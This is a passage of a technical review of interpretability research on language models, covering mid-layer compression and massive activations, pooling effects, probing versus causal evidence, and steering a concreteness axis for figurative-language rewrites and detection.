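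*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 32-task evaluation on five other decoders with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and was 10–20% better there than in early or late layers. This is evidence against the idea that the last few layers are usually best, but it doesn't rule out a dip in the middle layers. The range covers half the network, so a curve that peaked at 35% and dipped at 50% would also fit this result.

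### How one token can compress a whole text

Researchers usually measure compression with an entropy. They take the hidden states of a text at one layer as a matrix $X$, with one row per token, and calculate its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. Each $\sigma_j^2$ is the amount of the rows' total squared length, or energy, that lies along the $j$-th singular direction. The entropy has the same formula as in Chakrabarti and colleagues' study of metaphors, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, but here $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ is the share of the energy along the $j$-th direction.

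Skean and colleagues found that this entropy drops in the middle layers of Pythia and rises again later, while in BERT it stays high throughout. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models. An image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture also had a drop, but image models trained in other ways did not show the same pattern. They conclude that training a model to predict what comes next causes the drop, and that the drop helps the model filter out noise.

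Evidence linking compression to performance comes from Pythia 410M, where entropy and similar measures all correlated strongly with task scores across the model's 24 layers. But any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate, so these correlations can't show that compression improves the representation.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. In many decoders, the first token's hidden state becomes enormous within the first few layers, often hundreds or thousands of times as long as those of other tokens. This is a massive activation. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They proved that

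$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the other tokens' energy that lies along the first token's direction, so it is between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\|Xv\|^2$, the energy along $v$, over all unit vectors $v$. If $v$ points in the direction of the first token's vector, this energy is all of $M$ plus a share $\alpha$ of $R$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least $M + \alpha R$.

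If $M$ = 10,000, $R$ = 100 and $\alpha$ = 0, the other tokens are all at right angles to the first, and the first direction holds at least 10,000/10,100, or 99%, of the energy. If there are 50 other tokens, each with a squared length of 2 and at right angles to one another, their entropy without the first token is log 50, or 3.9, the highest possible for 50 vectors. Including the first token lowers the entropy to 0.09. By this measure the text is almost completely compressed, even though the other 50 vectors are as varied as possible.

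The experiments fit the theory well. Across layers, changes in the length of the first token's vector had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy over six models. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was nearly equal to the theoretical limit.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the start token, a special token placed before every text. The start token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy, which normally drops to 0.02, stayed at 0.4–0.5. The intervention also removed the attention sink, which is the tendency of many attention heads to give most of their weight to the first token even though it carries no information about the text. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages, and the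 researchers had to intervene at all of them to eliminate the compression.

This is strong evidence about what causes the compression valley. But they don't report results on the embedding tasks after the intervention, so we don't know whether removing the compression would make the middle layers better or worse at representing meaning. If entropy mostly reflects the size of one uninformative vector, removing the compression may make little difference, and the disagreement over whether compression helps or harms would be about a number that has little to do with the words.

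### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use massive activations to divide the network into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely and tokens exchange a lot of information. From about 20% to 85%, the massive activation is present, the hidden states are compressed, and attention sinks limit further mixing between tokens. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors have grown enough for the entropy to recover, and attention focuses on a few positions, such as the token itself or the one before it.

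They argue that performance on embedding tasks peaks in the compression phase, while predicting the next token needs all three phases. When they converted intermediate hidden states directly into answers to multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed until about 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply.

The compression phase covers about two thirds of the network's layers, and in Llama 3 8B the massive activation is present in almost every layer. The mid-depth valley covers only a fifth of the layers. If compression damaged the representation, the damage should start much earlier than 40% depth and last much longer.

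The valley coincides more closely with the growth of ordinary tokens' vectors, which begins at about 40–60% of the depth, where the multiple-choice answers also start to improve. Perhaps token identity and sentence meaning become harder to read because the model is starting to add information about its prediction. This would fit the view that models process a word before forming a prediction, though by itself it doesn't explain why token identity later becomes easier to read again. Attention heads that focus on the token itself might restore this information, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find these heads mainly in the last phase, after the recovery has begun.

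### Sharp collapse and gradual compression

Li and Subramani collected the hidden states of target words from many sentences. As another measure of compression, they counted how many principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) are needed to explain a given share of the variance. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, this number falls sharply in the middle layers, where one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance, and it rises again only near the end. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, it declines gradually, and hundreds of components are needed to explain the same share at every depth. The models with the sharp drop also have a few extremely large values in their hidden states. The maximum is about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B.

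For Llama, this seems to contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found extreme compression and a massive activation in Llama 3 8B. But they included the start token in their matrix, while Li and Subramani used only target words, which never include it. The two results are compatible if almost all of Llama's compression comes from the start token and the representations of the words stay varied.

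The sharp collapse in the other models could have a similar cause. Llama and Gemma put a start token before every text, but GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally don't, so their first token is usually part of the text itself. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that models trained without a start token form an attention sink at whichever token comes first. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activation in Qwen3-4B, which also has no start token, to a single layer whose normalisation step and feed-forward network make the first token's vector hundreds of times larger. After that layer, the vector is nearly the same for any text, and later layers hardly change it.

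So when a target word opens a sentence in one of these models, the probe receives a very long vector that has little to do with the word. A few such cases would be enough to produce a collapse. If 1% of the collected vectors are 100 times as long as the rest and all point the same way, they account for about 99% of the variance. Whether this happened in Li and Subramani's data depends on how many target words came first in their sentences. Repeating the analysis without those words would show how much of the contrast between model families remains.

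The table compares the two kinds of compression with the change in lexeme accuracy, in percentage points, before and after the middle of the network.

| Model | Compression of target words | Accuracy, 25% to 50% depth | Accuracy, 50% to 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | gradual | −12.3 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | gradual | −12.8 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | gradual | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sharp | −18.3 | +3.9 |
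| Pythia-6.9B | sharp | −6.3 | −3.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | sharp | −9.0 | −4.7 |

Word-identity accuracy dips and recovers in three of the six models. Two of these compress gradually, including Gemma, which shows the clearest recovery, and the third collapses sharply. A collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dip, though six models are too few to rule out a connection between the two.

### Whether averaging creates part of the dip

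Pooling reduces a text to one vector, either by averaging its hidden states or by taking the last one. If the average includes a first token whose hidden state has a very large norm, the vector may reflect that token more than the rest of the text.

Suppose the first token's vector has length 100 and is the same in every text, and the other tokens' vectors average to a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. In a short text with ten other tokens, the first token contributes ten times as much to the text's average vector as all the others combined. In a long text with a hundred others, the contributions are equal. Two short texts with unrelated meanings then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, while a short text and a long text with the same meaning have a similarity of only 0.77. Because similarity here depends more on length than on meaning, retrieval should suffer most, since it compares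 short queries with long documents.

Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens for the pretrained and instruction-tuned models but used the last token's vector for the two embedding models. On the embedding tasks, scores for the averaged vectors dipped in the middle layers, while scores for the last-token vectors stayed level or rose slowly. Their triplet test is a better comparison because it applied both methods to the same models. Scores for the averaged vectors again often dipped in the middle layers, while those for the last-token vectors typically stayed level or rose gradually. Averaging may therefore cause part of the mid-layer dip in sentence-meaning scores.

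The last token isn't an ideal comparison, however. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that the quality of last-token vectors drops sharply as texts get longer, because a single position has to encode the whole text. If these vectors represent a text poorly at every depth, their quality can't fall as far in the middle layers. The simplest check would be to average over all tokens except the first, which would remove the massive activation in most cases and change little else.

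Averaging over tokens is unlikely to explain the whole dip in the middle layers. A trained classifier can ignore irrelevant directions, so the first token's massive activation should harm classification less than retrieval, yet classification performance also dips. If averaging were the cause, the dip should also appear in every layer where the massive activation is present, which in some models is nearly all of them.

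It's also unclear how far pooling could explain the disagreement over the best layer. Skean and colleagues averaged all tokens when they compared altered versions of the same text, but neither they nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues specify how they pooled tokens for the embedding tasks. If both groups averaged them, their models would have done best in the layers where the first token should interfere most.

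The token-identity probes don't pool, since they classify each position separately. In a 50-token passage, the first position is 2% of the data, so accuracy would fall by at most two points even if the massive activation made that token impossible to identify. Other tokens, such as punctuation marks, sometimes have massive activations too, but they are few, so the dip in token-identity accuracy needs another explanation. Li and Subramani's probes also take single words as input, and their dips of 12 to 18 points are far too large to come from a few words at the start of sentences.

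KaLM provides some evidence that compression isn't the explanation either. Its developers started from Gemma 3's weights and removed the causal mask. Rizwan and colleagues found that KaLM's entropy stays roughly constant with depth but that it still has a similar valley, and they conclude that the valley is more than a side effect of changing entropy. This is only one model, though, and its scores on the embedding tasks level off in the middle rather than clearly falling. Because Gemma 3 was trained with the mask, the valley may have formed during that training, along with the compression, and remained when the compression disappeared.

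## Whether models use the concreteness that probes find

A probe for a property can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe finds. The probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property, or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the hidden state may represent the property without any later layer using it.

Some of the information that probes can decode from a decoder's hidden states cannot affect its output. After the last layer, the hidden state at "window" is used only to predict the next token. If the prompt continues after "window", that prediction is discarded, so replacing the state with random numbers would not change the model's reply.

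*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing those hidden states no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe uses to separate true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the features that affect the model's answers. It identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features. The features most important to the probe and those that most influenced the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling features important to both flipped up to 27% of the outputs, compared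 with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

### What an intervention adds

In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the output changes too. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her", or the reverse. Like concreteness, verb bias comes in degrees.

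Language models tend to repeat sentence structures from the preceding text. Zhou and colleagues averaged Llama hidden states taken after several example sentences to produce vectors that capture this tendency, with one set for each combination of verb and structure. Adding such a vector at the verb of a new sentence made the model more likely to use the same structure. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, this worked from layer 15 onwards but not reliably at layer 10.

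Zhou and colleagues then located a direction that encoded verb bias and edited the vectors along it. Replacing each bias $b$ with $1-b$ reversed the relationship between the verbs' original biases and the model's preferences. Giving every verb the same extreme bias nearly eliminated the differences between verbs. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce both patterns, so this is good evidence that the encoded bias affects the output. The vectors also contained a signal for how unexpected a structure was for its verb, but they found that the model didn't use this signal when choosing a structure.

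Intervening on hidden states shows whether a model uses a property only if researchers measure the model's own output. Li and Subramani shifted hidden states from one inflection towards another, such as from "jumped" towards "jumping", and a probe then usually classified them as the new inflection. They did not test the effect on generated text, which they list as a limitation. The shift and the probe are both based on differences between the same groups of words, so they should agree even if the model does not use those differences.

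### Steering rewrites along the concreteness axis

Ghosh and Jiang did test the model's output. They asked each model to rewrite a sentence "clearly and naturally", without mentioning figurative language, and shifted its hidden state at one layer while it wrote:

$$h_{\text{steer}}^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha u$$

Here $u$ is the concreteness axis, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift, which was +40 (towards the concrete end) for 100 figurative sentences and −40 for 100 literal ones. Two people judged whether each rewrite as a whole was literal or figurative. The table gives the number of sentences out of 100 that changed type.

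| Model | Layer | Figurative to literal, unsteered | Figurative to literal, steered | Literal to figurative, unsteered | Literal to figurative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 42 | 71 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 of 36 | 45 | 68 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemma2-9B | 27 of 42 | 52 | 67 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 of 24 | 39 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

Steering works much better towards literal language than towards figurative language, even after accounting for the rewrites that were literal without it. Without steering, Llama left 58 of the figurative sentences figurative, and steering made a net 29 of those (50%) literal. The share was 31% in Gemma2 and 59% in GPT-OSS. Steering towards figurative language changed only 9 to 15% of the sentences.

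Ghosh and Jiang attribute this asymmetry to the difficulty of figurative writing, which requires finding a suitable comparison that preserves the meaning. The prompt's request for clear and natural wording probably contributes, since it favours literal language. Larger shifts didn't solve the problem, because they often made the output noisy.

A similar asymmetry appears when researchers steer the language a model writes in. Srivastav (2026) found in *Steering the Language Axis* that steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, though the pattern didn't carry over consistently to Chinese and Spanish. English is a common default for these models, as literal wording seems to be when they rewrite text, and it may be easier to push a model towards what it already tends to do.

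### The missing random direction

Ghosh and Jiang compared steered rewrites only with unsteered ones. They report no test of steering in a random direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model rather than from the particular direction they chose. A disturbance that made the model paraphrase more freely might remove some figures of speech, but it might also produce odd wording that people judge to be figurative.

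Srivastav's experiment used a random shift as a control. In Qwen3.5-2B, a shift along the language axis at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random shift of the same length made 2.7% Chinese. General disturbance therefore can't explain the effect.

A completely random direction is a fairly easy control to beat, because it needn't resemble the ways hidden states normally vary. *SteerCheck* (2026) also uses random directions within the eight dimensions where activations vary most, and directions built from the original data with randomly flipped signs. For the concreteness axis, the equivalent of flipping signs would be to assign the nouns to the "concrete" and "abstract" groups at random. A simpler check would be to apply −40 to the figurative sentences as well. If this also produced more literal rewrites, the direction of the shift would matter less than its size.

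The size of the shift is also hard to interpret. Ghosh and Jiang used a shift of 40 in every model, but that is larger relative to a short hidden state than to a long one. Srivastav divides the length of the shift by the length of the hidden state, which allows comparisons across models and layers.

### Changing the wording or the interpretation

Ghosh and Jiang reason that if the axis governs how a model interprets a noun, shifting the state along it should change how figurative the output is. But in their examples, the interpretation seems to stay the same. One steered rewrite turned "She was the gatekeeper of her family's secrets" into "Her family's secrets were her responsibility to keep". If the model had started to take "gatekeeper" literally, it would have written about a gate. Instead, it stated the figurative meaning plainly, replacing a concrete noun with an abstract one even though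 the shift was towards concreteness.

The opposite shift turned a sentence about pushing a heavy door open into "The heavy door battled her attempts to push it open". The noun "door" is still concrete, but the verb "battled" is figurative. The axis therefore seems to influence how literal the wording is, which isn't the same as how concrete the noun is. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledge that the axis may also carry correlated features, and that a shift along it may change more than concreteness.

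The intervention shifted the hidden states while the model was writing, after it had read the original sentence. The results can therefore show that the axis affects writing, but not that the model uses it to understand "window". A vector can also steer the model successfully without recreating a state the model naturally uses, a distinction that *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets out to test.

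Removing the axis while the model reads would be a better test of whether it needs this information. Srivastav gives a formula for removing a direction:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

where $\mu$ is the average hidden state at that layer. This moves every state to the average position along $u$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. If a model could still tell a window of opportunity from a kitchen window afterwards, it wouldn't need the axis to do so. The idiom knockouts of Oh and colleagues did intervene during reading, which makes them better evidence of use, but they disabled whole components rather than concreteness in particular.

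### The axis as a detector of figurative language

Ghosh and Jiang also used the axis to classify nouns as figurative or literal in six existing datasets, without training it on any of them. They compared it with a classifier trained on each dataset using the full hidden state. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, along with what is known about the nouns in the two classes.

| Dataset | Type | Axis | Trained classifier | Nouns in the two classes |
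|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGPIE | Idioms | 0.952 | 0.985 | Mostly from different expressions |
| EPIE | Idioms | 0.953 | 0.992 | Unclear |
| VUA | Metaphors | 0.957 | 0.976 | No matching reported |
| MUNCH | Metaphors | 0.932 | 0.951 | No matching reported |
| ConMeC | Metonymy | 0.602 | 0.626 | From a shared list |
| MetFuse | Metonymy | 0.857 | 0.963 | Swapped within each pair |

The scores for idioms and metaphors are impressive for a single direction learned from Wikipedia. But if the figurative examples contain different nouns from the literal ones, the direction may be separating different words rather than literal and figurative uses of the same word.

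The nouns probably do differ in MAGPIE. Haagsma, Bos and Nissim (2020) report in *MAGPIE* that 59% of the dataset's 1,756 expressions occur only as idioms, and that fewer than 5% are close to evenly split between idiomatic and literal uses. In *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets*, Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados (2023) trained BERT to classify MAGPIE's expressions as idiomatic or literal without their sentences. Its macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight, was 91.1 out of 100, against 94.8 with the sentences. Even for expressions absent from the training data, it scored 79.9 without the sentences and 87.7 with them.

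For VUA, Boisson and colleagues drew literal examples, wherever possible, from expressions that also occur as metaphors. With this matching, BERT scored 63.3 without the surrounding sentence and 85.4 with it. Ghosh and Jiang describe no such matching. *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (2025) notes that MUNCH comes from the VUA corpus, so Ghosh and Jiang's two metaphor datasets aren't independent.

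A more basic question is whether EPIE labels which examples are literal. Ghosh and Jiang say they took literal nouns from examples explicitly marked as non-idiomatic. But *EPIE Dataset* (Saxena and Paul, 2020) describes marking where an idiom's words occur, including literal occurrences, and mentions no label that distinguishes literal from idiomatic uses. *Potential Idiomatic Expression (PIE)-English* (2021) also notes that EPIE doesn't specify how many of its samples are literal.

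Unlike BERT, the axis never saw these datasets' labels, so it can't have memorised which expressions are usually idioms. It could still benefit if one class had more concrete nouns. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and their means differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the norms' standard deviation of 1.01 for nouns, an AUROC of 0.95 would require the literal nouns to be 2.35 points more concrete on average, on a five-point scale. That is a very large difference, so the norms alone probably don't explain the scores. Smaller differences could still raise them.

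The 500 pairs written by GPT-5.1 are a fairer test because both sentences in a pair use the same noun, although the surrounding words differ. The axis reached about 0.90 on these pairs. Oddly, it did better on VUA, even though VUA includes very conventional metaphors and the GPT-5.1 pairs were written to show a clear contrast. Differences between VUA's nouns would help to explain this.

### Why the metonymy scores differ

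Metonymy is calling something by the name of a related thing, as when "the stadium" means the fans. For *ConMeC*, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) collected 6,000 Wikipedia sentences using a shared list of nouns and verbs, and had people label the target nouns. The axis does little better than chance on this dataset. Ghosh and Jiang say this is because metonymy changes concreteness less than metaphor does, which makes sense because fans are as tangible as a stadium.

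However, the classifier trained on Llama's full hidden state does almost as badly, so the information may be missing from that state. BERT, which reads in both directions, classified 86.6% of the ConMeC sentences correctly. In a sentence like "The bus decided to skip our stop today", the verb after "bus" shows that the word means the driver. If Ghosh and Jiang read the hidden state at the noun within the sentence, as their description suggests, Llama's causal mask would keep information about the verb out of that state.

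Ghosh and Jiang (2026) created the metonymic sentences in *MetFuse* by replacing the noun in parallel literal sentences. For example, "The researchers formed a rational statement" becomes "The laboratory formed a rational statement". The literal subject is always a noun for people, and the metonymic one is usually a place or institution. A classifier can therefore do well by telling people from places, without recognising metonymy. Ghosh and Jiang attribute the higher score on MetFuse to its narrower range of metonymy, but the change of noun is at least as plausible an explanation.

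### One direction or several

If concreteness occupied several directions, removing one of them might leave the model with all the information it needs. Ghosh and Jiang's AUROC fell as they added directions, but that doesn't rule out several directions, because they averaged the scores, and the formula above shows how much difference averaging can make.

Suppose one direction separates literal from figurative sentences by 1.8 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.90. Averaging its score with that of an unrelated direction that has the same spread but carries no information lowers the AUROC to 0.82. If the second direction is as informative as the first and independent of it, averaging raises the AUROC to 0.96 when their signs agree and lowers it to 0.50 when they are opposite.

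### Disabling units that carry concreteness

In a conference abstract, *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing concreteness information. They identified the feed-forward units in Gemma2-9B-IT and Qwen3-8B that contributed most to predicting concreteness, set those units' activations to zero, and compared the results with those from disabling random units. The table gives the correlation between the models' and people's concreteness ratings.

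| Model | Intact | Random units disabled | Concreteness units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-IT | 0.472 | 0.423 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.660 |

The effect is large and fairly specific in Gemma2. In Qwen3, disabling random units accounts for more than half of the drop, and most of the model's ability to rate concreteness survives. Qwen3 may spread this information over more units, or the method may have missed the important ones.

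Yao and colleagues also used the models' hidden states to predict brain activity, recorded with fMRI while people processed language. Disabling the concreteness units lowered the prediction score for the angular gyrus, a region involved in processing concrete concepts, by 0.042 in Gemma2 and 0.010 in Qwen3. Disabling random units raised the score by 0.004 in Gemma2 and 0.032 in Qwen3. Because disabling random units in Qwen3 changed the score about three times as much as disabling the concreteness units, the effect of the concreteness units in that model is hard to distinguish from noise.

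The brain scores are, in any case, weak evidence about whether a model uses concreteness. After disabling the units, Yao and colleagues retrained the regression that predicts brain activity, so the score measures what a linear predictor can still recover from the hidden states. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that removing concreteness from word vectors made them match human judgments less well. This shows that concreteness contributes to the match, but again not that a model uses it.

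The drop in Gemma2's ratings is more direct evidence, because it is a change in the model's behaviour. But the information about concreteness that a model has to use to rate concreteness may not be needed to understand an ordinary sentence about a window of opportunity.
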